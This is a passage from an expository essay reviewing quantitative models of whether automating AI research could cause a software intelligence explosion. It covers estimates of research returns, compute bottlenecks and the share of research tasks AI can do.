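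*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that hand-written environments are too few for large-scale training. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to build environments automatically. An AI system that can write a task and a reliable scoring program could turn compute into training data in fields where checking an answer is easier than finding it. This would be harder where nobody knows how to write the scoring program, or where the score depends on events outside the computer.

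If most gains come from algorithms that use data better, a forecaster can keep one measure of software efficiency, provided it reflects savings in data as well as compute. If AI systems can build their own training environments, one measure may also work for the skills those environments cover, because the supply of data then grows with AI research. But if progress depends on new text, expert-built tasks or slow real-world feedback, the forecaster needs to add a second growth equation for data, with its own costs and delays.

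Laboratories could measure how much new data and new methods each contribute by training an old method on new data and a new method on old data. Published experiments already show that both contribute. Kim and colleagues improved the method while keeping the text fixed, and Niklaus and colleagues compared different kinds of text. Both experiments used models much smaller than the largest ones, for which a shortage of data would matter most.

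## Counting AI researchers as copies of one model

The simplest way to set ε, which measures how much research effort grows as software improves, is to count researchers. Once AI can do all AI research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If research effort also doubles, ε is 1.

### A growing workforce of equal ability

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this loop with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled and the chips can run two researchers. Later doublings take more papers because the easiest improvements come first. The outcome depends on how fast that requirement grows:

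| Researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second, where any number of doublings would fit into eight months. If each doubling required twice as many papers as the last, progress would keep a constant pace, because the workforce would grow exactly as fast as the difficulty. The long-run returns to software research, *r*, are 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and an *r* of 1 gives the constant pace.

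Every copy in this model has the same research ability, and the feedback loop increases only the number of copies. That number still meets three of the four requirements for an explosion: workforces can be ranked by it, it has a unit, and a larger workforce produces more of the software that enlarges it. Only the requirement of sufficient return remains to be shown. Counting copies also avoids having to define "twice as intelligent". This is the best case for the claim that effective compute can replace intelligence in Good's argument.

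Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the workforce as a formula:

L = H + S × K/c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI systems, and *c* is the compute that one copy needs with base-year software. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 10,000 copies has a workforce of 11,000. If software efficiency (S) rises tenfold, the workforce grows to 101,000. People soon make up a negligible share of the workforce, which then grows in proportion to S.

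Whitfill and Wu point out that explosive growth in S implies explosive growth only in the number of AI systems. For the systems to become smarter as well, their intelligence would have to rise without limit as effective training compute grows. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind therefore doesn't follow from growth in the number of systems alone.

### What the loop takes for granted

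This loop can start only once AI can do research. Eth and Davidson begin with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. With less capable systems, extra copies would end up waiting for people. The copies-only loop keeps this initial condition from Good's argument, which also starts with a very capable machine.

The initial number of copies could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions of copies within a few years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute means each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies.

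But the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. This affects how fast progress is at the start, but whether progress accelerates afterwards still depends on *r*.

The formula also counts researchers as interchangeable units of labour. This is doubtful if each copy is weaker than the person it replaces, and it can fail even for excellent researchers, because some discoveries have to come one after another. The growth equation sets no limit on the benefit of parallel work. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a sudden, enormous increase in researchers would make software progress almost instantaneous in such a model, although real researchers would still have to wait for experiments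 to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. Ho and Whitfill think his equation solves the problem but is harder to fit to data.

### Published estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson collected central estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. They give a range only for image recognition.

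| Field | *r* | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | – |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It is the median type of algorithm's improvement on large problems, 28 per cent a year, divided by the growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent. For language models, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition.

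The only estimate below 1 is the one for chess programs, which also has the best data on results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. Researchers can follow chess programs' ratings over time, but in most other fields they have only an average growth rate. However, the chess programs in question did not use deep learning, so they may be a poor guide to modern AI.

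Measuring research effort is also difficult. Epoch AI counted researchers who published papers on image recognition, but progress in one field often relies on ideas from another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature used in language models that came from computer vision. They suspect that a broader count, including university research, would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher *r*.

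Modeling the copies-only loop requires an estimate of the efficiency of *running* models, but the figure for image recognition measures the efficiency of training them. OpenAI found that the two improved at similar rates for image classifiers, with running efficiency doubling every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. The rates can differ for language models. If an invention achieves the same performance with half the parameters, the Chinchilla rule implies that the model also needs only half the data, so training takes a quarter as much compute and running the model takes half as much.

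Eth and Davidson estimated *r* at roughly 0.5 to 2 after allowing for post-training, greater ability and fixed hardware. They gave a software intelligence explosion a 30 to 60 per cent chance if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month, *r* is 0.7 and parallel researchers never duplicate work, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as good within a year, which is roughly how much AI capacity was growing each year from hardware and software combined when they wrote.

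### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden turned this kind of loop into a forecast. They start with a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much mental work, but its software improves only about 15 times as fast. With experiment compute fixed and some duplication among parallel researchers, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5.

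They compared this with surveys of AI researchers, which implied speed-ups of 10 to 28. They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. For *r* they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. (Their *r* already includes the effect of fixed experiment compute, so it equals ε × λ/β in the notation of the growth equation, and the threshold is still 1.) They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

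| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here means the combined effect of better software and more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half of past progress, so matching three years of progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement at the past rate.

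Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up. At eight times the recent pace, six years of software progress takes nine months, even if the pace never rises again. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that progress keeps accelerating, which Davidson and Houlden also put at about 60 per cent.

New systems also take time to train. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But the company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training rather than to improve the models. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the probabilities changed by no more than about two percentage points.

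### Counting greater ability as extra copies

The forecast goes beyond the copies-only loop, because its *r* includes gains in ability. It converts them on the copies scale, which Eth and Davidson also use: a gain counts as a doubling if it raises research output as much as twice as many copies would. Davidson and Houlden reach their median in six steps:

| Step | Reason | *r* after this step |
|---|---|---|
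| Start with image recognition | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.4 |
| Include greater ability | A doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies | 2.8 |
| Include post-training | Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting also help | 4 |
| Hold experiment compute fixed | The number of experiments grows more slowly | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed | Larger machines no longer open up new easy gains | 1.7 |
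| Move forward to 2030 | Researchers will have used up more of the easy gains | 1.2 |

Without the doubling for greater ability, the median *r* would be 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* from efficiency gains alone and get about 1 to 2, but that estimate leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together multiply *r* by 0.3. Applying them would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. These reductions may be too large here, since methods that let a finished model run on less compute need fewer big experiments. Even so, on these figures the loop looks unlikely to explode if it avoids any scale of ability, and the version that explodes at the median needs such a scale.

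If software is measured by its research output, better software produces more research by definition, as with Chalmers's G. The factual question is how much a given improvement in training increases that output. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of two because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Half a doubling comes from the model needing less compute to run, and the rest comes from greater ability, which is harder to measure.

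Using a constant factor of two also assumes that ability and headcount trade off at the same rate throughout the takeoff. This is the separability condition again, and it may well fail. When experiments are scarce, choosing them better could be worth more than doubling the staff, but a company with idle chips might gain more from the extra staff.

### What a million-fold rise would bring

Davidson and Houlden use a conversion from Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) to describe where an explosion might lead. Greenblatt suggests that each tenfold rise in effective compute could give a company three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals, like a software engineer moving from 1,000th best to 50th. Six tenfold rises would give about 1,000 times the copies, four times the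 speed and a nearly 100-million-fold rise in rank. A company that started with 30,000 systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

The threefold rise in copies has some basis in the Chinchilla rule, under which training software that is ten times as efficient also makes a model of given ability about three times as cheap to run. Greenblatt presents the division among copies, speed and ability as one plausible choice and calls the whole analysis speculative. The evidence on ability comes from comparisons with the spread of human performance, in standard deviations:

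| Comparison | Gain per tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams taken by people | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in coding and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

Greenblatt gives the most weight to the evidence from language models and settles on about 1.2. Estimates from individual exams ranged from 0.5 to 1.9, and the two models differed by perhaps 10- to 30-fold in effective compute. Exams and contests also consist of short problems with known answers, so they reveal little about research. The comparison with brains is even weaker, because people with larger brains may differ in other ways that affect their test scores.

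The choice of scale matters even more beyond the human range. Greenblatt describes a system better than any person by how many Earths one would have to search to find its equal. On the ranking scale, a million-fold rise in effective compute produces a system equal to the best person from about a million Earths in a typical research field. On the standard-deviation scale, the same rise puts the system 11 standard deviations above the median of its profession. If ability followed a normal distribution that far out, finding such a person in a profession of two million would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> Earths. Redwood Research prefers standard deviations overall but thinks ranking may fit better near the top of the human range. Chalmers's difficulty about units applies here too, because both scales roughly fit existing systems but give enormously different results for the forecast ones.

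### Experiments as a second input

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion that supply is fixed. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. With K now standing for experiment compute and L for mental work, Whitfill and Wu write research effort as

R = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

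where γ is the weight on compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. With equal weights and fixed compute, extra mental work raises research effort by these factors:

| σ | 1,000 times the mental work | 1,000,000 times the mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 |

If σ is above 1, mental work can replace experiments well enough that the condition for an explosion is λ > β, as in the copies-only loop. If σ is 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed human staff could then also produce an explosion.

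In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) examines a version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. This ceiling rules out endless acceleration but is much higher than the eightfold median in the forecast.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. σ is above 1 if companies respond to a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute relative to wages by raising compute per employee by more than 1 per cent. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

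In a second version, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest model. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Better software doesn't increase the number of these experiments, because it benefits the experiments and the largest training run equally. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

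The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way.

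Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones may matter more than either estimate. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If this ability to extrapolate stays fixed, the second version's conclusion doesn't change. If AI systems kept getting better at it, they could in effect run more experiments on the same chips. But that would require better researchers, and the copies-only loop only increases their number.

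### How much depends on the guesses

One objection to the forecast is that it does precise arithmetic with guessed parameters. For example, Davidson and Houlden lower *r* by only a quarter when they hold experiment compute fixed. The simulation gives mental work and experiments equal weight, which would imply halving *r* if both had grown equally fast in the past. They chose a smaller cut because the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies have not been able to run more experiments of that size over time.

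Ho and Whitfill would cut *r* by much more, about two-thirds. They estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research costs. That leaves mental work with a weight of one-third, so ε is one-third instead of 1. They also estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3 a year (in natural logarithms), its staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Weighting compute and staff by their shares of cost gives an *r* of about 0.96 before the cut and 0.32 after it. Cutting by two-thirds instead of a quarter in the six-step table would lower the median from 1.2 to 0.53.

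The consequences are large. The next table uses the equation and median initial speed-up from Davidson and Houlden but, for simplicity, holds *r* constant:

| *r* | Reason for the value | Time for three years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Published median | 6 months |
| 1.0 | No acceleration | 9 months |
| 0.6 | Greater ability not counted | 5.6 years |
| 0.53 | Larger cut for fixed experiment compute | 12 years |

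Davidson and Houlden largely accept the objection. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and offer an online version where readers can enter their own values. They defend only a broad conclusion about AI progress over one year. It could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but it will not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change. Two variants of the model support the same conclusion, but they use much the same guesses for *r* and the initial speed-up, so they test the model's form more than its inputs.

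Ho and Whitfill argue that further modelling of existing data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software, to measure how far mental work can replace experiments. It could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. A reader of their essay doubted that such experiments were the right approach and suggested studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

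## Estimating the share of research tasks AI can do

Until AI can do all AI research, some tasks will still need people, however many copies of an AI system are running. A takeoff model that starts from current systems therefore has to track both the share of research tasks AI can do and the number of copies a company can run. Forecasters have usually derived this share from effective compute (E).

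### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covers all *cognitive tasks*, the parts of any job that someone could do remotely or does with the brain. For a plumber, this includes deciding how to fix a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. In the central scenario, training AI that can do 20 per cent of these tasks takes 10<sup>32</sup> operations with 2020 software, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10<sup>36</sup>. Davidson interpolates for shares in between, according to the summary *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

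Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, adopts Davidson's gap and gives a formula for the interpolation. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate every task, G the gap in factors of ten, and f<sub>0</sub> the share of tasks that AI can do at the bottom of the gap. While E is inside the gap, the share is

f = f<sub>0</sub> + (1 − f<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − log<sub>10</sub>(T/E)/G)

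Davidson's central values are 20 per cent for f<sub>0</sub> and 4 for G, so each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. That share is 40 per cent at 10<sup>33</sup> operations, 60 per cent at 10<sup>34</sup> and 80 per cent at 10<sup>35</sup>.

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the link between training compute and automation as consistent with research on scaling. But that research has mostly measured how loss falls as compute rises, and a lower loss doesn't show how many tasks a system can do. Estimates for both ends of the gap therefore have to come from other evidence.

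Davidson considers any gap from one to eight factors of ten plausible. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five factors of ten. The gap would be wider if AI could learn the easier tasks from examples that take seconds of thought but needed examples that take months of thought for the rest.

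Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain that is 10 per cent bigger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big would be associated with about 120 if the pattern held that far, an extrapolation Davidson calls heroic. That difference seems enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be a factor of about 100. This estimate measures human ability with one number, so it brings back the assumption that using a share of tasks seemed to avoid. Davidson points out that it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, since a system that is limited overall may still automate many tasks. Davidson's separate "one-dimensional" model, which also ignores this unevenness, gives a takeoff of six months to two years. In the task-based model, the median time from 20 to 100 per cent is about three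 years.

The time also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Without help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 3.7 years at the 12-fold rate in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later update of the model. A wider gap makes takeoff slower, but if T stays the same, it also makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of effective compute.

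To estimate how much partial automation helps, Davidson assumes that extra work on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on others. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − f). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks multiplies output by at most the cube of that number. Automating half the tasks speeds up research 2- to 8-fold, and automating three-quarters speeds it up 4- to 64-fold. In Davidson's simulations, AI's contribution cuts the time to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5.

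### One order for all tasks

Both models rank all tasks in a single order. *GATE* numbers them from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex, and a system that can do task 0.6 can do every task with a lower number. Extra inference compute lets a system do somewhat more complex tasks than its training alone would allow, but the order of tasks stays the same. The compute needed to run a task rises exponentially with its number.

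The model makes a strong assumption that each task has one fixed requirement in effective compute, and that better software reduces the compute needed to automate every task by the same factor. Ordering the tasks by the compute they need is a weaker assumption, since any set of tasks can be ordered this way. Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed to automate programming tasks by a factor of ten but does nothing for judging research proposals. Only the programming tasks should move earlier in the order. In the model, software efficiency (S) instead rises by some average amount, and AI becomes able to do the next tasks in the order, whether or not the method helps with them. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, and that tasks may differ in more ways than complexity.

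Davidson notes that the AI that can do all tasks might be "many narrow AIs working together" and thinks the Open Philanthropy model fits this reading better than a single general system. No one system would then need to be good at everything, unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine. But each narrow system would have its own effective compute, and the model includes only the effective compute of the largest training run.

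The two models also have different feedback loops. In Davidson's, AI does a growing share of software and hardware research. He assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might do 40 per cent of research tasks by the time it can do 20 per cent of all tasks. In *GATE*, research depends on how much people invest in it. Automation raises economic output, and investors put part of the increase into chips and research, so an AI system's skill at research has no direct effect on the loop.

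### When students can't replace an expert

The growth equation for software uses a single number, R, for the sum of everyone's contributions to research. Tadepalli objects that quantity could then make up for any shortage of quality. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and finds it just as implausible that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

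Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and tracks two quantities. *Capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency*, ν, is how much work AI does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A<sup>−μ</sup>

ν = *c* A<sup>η</sup>

A 1 per cent rise in A reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent and raises efficiency, ν, by η per cent. The supply of AI labour is X = νZ, where Z is the physical compute for running AI researchers. Tadepalli expresses X as an equivalent number of human researchers. Both Z and the number of people, L, stay fixed.

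Let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1. If the company divides people and compute among the tasks in the best way, research effort is

R = (α<sup>1/σ</sup> X<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup> L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

This holds as long as AI labour is plentiful enough to handle the automated tasks without human help. Otherwise people help with those tasks too, and R is simply L + X. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, research effort compares with that of the human staff alone as follows:

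| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour is fixed at ten times the human staff, research effort can't exceed 11 times its human-only level, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the same labour is spread over more tasks.

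The table reflects two limits on research effort:

R ≤ L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

R ≤ L + X

The upper one is the ceiling that people's tasks impose. It has the same form as Davidson's, whose cube corresponds to a σ of two-thirds. As technology improves, this ceiling rises in proportion to A<sup>μ/(1−σ)</sup>, while the supply of AI labour rises in proportion to A<sup>η</sup>. In the long run research effort grows at the slower of these rates. Putting that into the growth equation gives two conditions for an explosion:

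efficiency returns: r<sub>E</sub> = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r<sub>C</sub> = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. Efficiency returns are the value of *r* for the efficiency of running AI systems. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If only efficiency returns exceed one, AI becomes very productive at the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people are automated too slowly. These tasks increasingly hold research back until they set its pace. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it occurs in many industries where machines do part of the work. If only capability returns exceed one, the company has too few AI researchers for all the tasks they could do. As in Jones's model, a nearly fixed number of researchers can't keep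 finding improvements at the same percentage rate.

Eth and Davidson assume full automation from the start, which removes the human ceiling and leaves only the condition on efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, since A<sup>−μ</sup> never reaches zero. The GATE formula reaches full automation at E = T, so human tasks can only be a temporary bottleneck. Whether they can hold back research forever depends partly on which curve the forecaster fits to the same early data. Tadepalli's curve makes the condition easier to compare with present trends, but gives little information about a company that is close to automating everything.

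### Estimating the two returns

Under steady growth, both returns are ratios of growth rates. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, which comes from averaging four published rates of software progress.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, *h*, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than *h* and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of researchers' working hours spent on tasks shorter than *h*.

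To estimate that fraction, Tadepalli fits a curve to the human completion times of tasks in METR's test suite:

1 − α ∝ *h*<sup>−k</sup>

The fitted *k* is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for people. In the suite, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the hours. A system with a four-hour horizon could therefore do 26 per cent of the work. By the fitted curve, it could do 70 per cent with an eight-hour horizon and 88 per cent with a sixteen-hour one. If *s* is the share of horizon growth that comes from software rather than training compute, then

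r<sub>C</sub> = *k* × *s* × growth of *h* / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The resulting exponent is 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, while making AI only 2.1 times as efficient.

Tadepalli then drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times:

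| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95 per cent interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of draws. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency prevents an explosion, and in 7 per cent, only capability prevents it. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The median capability return is well below the central estimate because most of the range for both *k* and σ lies below their central values.

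Efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws, which Tadepalli considers the more robust result. Both returns are calculated by dividing by the growth rate of research effort, so an error in that rate can change whether an explosion occurs but not which return is lower. For example, counting experiment compute as part of research effort raises the growth rate from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns to 0.80. The model otherwise omits experiment compute, which is one of the largest possible bottlenecks.

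The estimate of capability returns is well above one, but it rests on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. When Tadepalli fits the curve only to tasks longer than an hour, *k* falls to 0.52, which alone would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks can't substitute for one another, would have about the same effect. Both changes together would reduce them to about 0.5. The sample also contains no research projects that take months, which would matter most for the far end of the curve.

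### What the two margins still share

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, but both still rise with a single level of technology, A, so a given improvement in A always brings the same percentage change in each. Developers can instead choose which to improve, by training a larger model that does new tasks or distilling an existing one so that it does old tasks with less compute. If a company noticed that it had too little AI labour, it could move researchers from capability to efficiency. Some of the surplus in capability returns might then make up for weak efficiency returns, which would make an explosion more likely than the simulation suggests.

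Measuring capability by task length also ranks all research tasks on a single scale again. An experienced researcher may need ten minutes to see that an experiment will be uninformative, and two days to clean a dataset. The scale implies that AI will learn to make the ten-minute judgement first. If AI remained poor at such judgements and they took up 5 per cent of research hours, the human-only share could never fall below 5 per cent. With σ at 0.61, research effort could then never exceed about 2,200 times that of the human staff, however long the time horizon became, so research could still accelerate very greatly but the acceleration could not sustain itself.

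Within each task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. An AI system that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. The objection about students therefore still applies on a smaller scale, since the model lets many mediocre research plans add up to one excellent plan. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is quite reasonable for a task like fixing known bugs, where a hundred adequate fixes may be as useful as a few elegant ones, but less reasonable for choosing a research direction. AI that chose better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

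### Narrow and broad capability

In Davidson's model, the same effective compute determines how much of AI research and how much of the wider economy AI can automate. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability from broad capability, which lets these two shares diverge. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into research, so whether software progress accelerates doesn't depend on broad capability.

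Broad capability needs a further condition. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises broad capability by *q* per cent. Then

growth of broad capability = *q* × growth of S

If *q* stays constant, broad capability accelerates whenever software does. If *q* falls as software improves, the two can diverge. Let *m* be the percentage change in *q* when S rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *superelasticity*, because it measures how an elasticity itself changes. In the notation of the growth equation, where software accelerates if λε − β is above zero, broad capability accelerates only if

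λε − β + *m* > 0

In the earlier case, where λε − β was 0.1, software grows twice as fast after ten doublings of S as it did at the start. If *m* is −0.2, *q* has by then fallen to a quarter of its original value, so broad capability grows only half as fast as at the start, even though software growth is accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues think *m* could be negative if a shortage of data limits broad capability. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so narrow capability may depend less on new data. They also call their clean division a strong simplification. Rapid progress would probably extend to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and could later spread to harder ones.

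This is close to Chalmers's version of the argument. Narrow capability corresponds to G, the capacity that amplifies itself, and broad capability to H, the capacity we care about. Chalmers left open how strongly the two correlate. Here, researchers could estimate a number for how the relationship changes during takeoff, which a correlation among present systems can't reveal. But narrow capability is still a single quantity, so a system that is excellent at speeding up code and poor at designing architectures gets one score for both skills, although they may contribute to research in very different ways.

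### Capability as a local coordinate

A modeller could also keep one number and claim less for it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes capability as a "local coordinate", which means that it tracks change near the present state without ranking all possible minds. To define it, Burtsev fixes a set of research tasks, a required standard for each, and the prices of compute and other resources. Capability, *x*, is then

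*x* = weighted average of ln(cost of a task at the base date / cost of the task now)

Suppose the set contains two equally weighted tasks. If one now costs a quarter as much as before and the other costs the same, *x* is 0.69, the same as if both costs had halved. The unit is therefore clear, but the score depends on which tasks are in the set and how they are weighted. A task that nobody could do at the base date has no original cost, so it can't be in the set. The same problem made some compute-equivalent gains infinite, and it limits how well *x* can measure AI's progress in new kinds of research.

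Whether progress amplifies itself depends on a *reproduction number*, a term Burtsev uses much as epidemiologists do. Suppose a small rise in *x* could make later research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain, 1.5 per cent, remains after testing, integration and training of the next system. If the same rise also uses up easy improvements and so makes research 1 per cent less productive, the reproduction number is 1.5 ÷ 1, or 1.5. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one. If *x* is the logarithm of software efficiency and feedback is immediate, the reproduction number equals ε × λ/β, the same product that determines whether progress amplifies itself in the growth equation.

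This condition doesn't specify a level of intelligence. AI progress could become self-amplifying while people still do much of the research, if their part of the process passes improvements on efficiently. Progress could also be fast without amplifying itself. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Delays also limit how fast progress can amplify itself. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to affect later research, a small lead takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers are at work.

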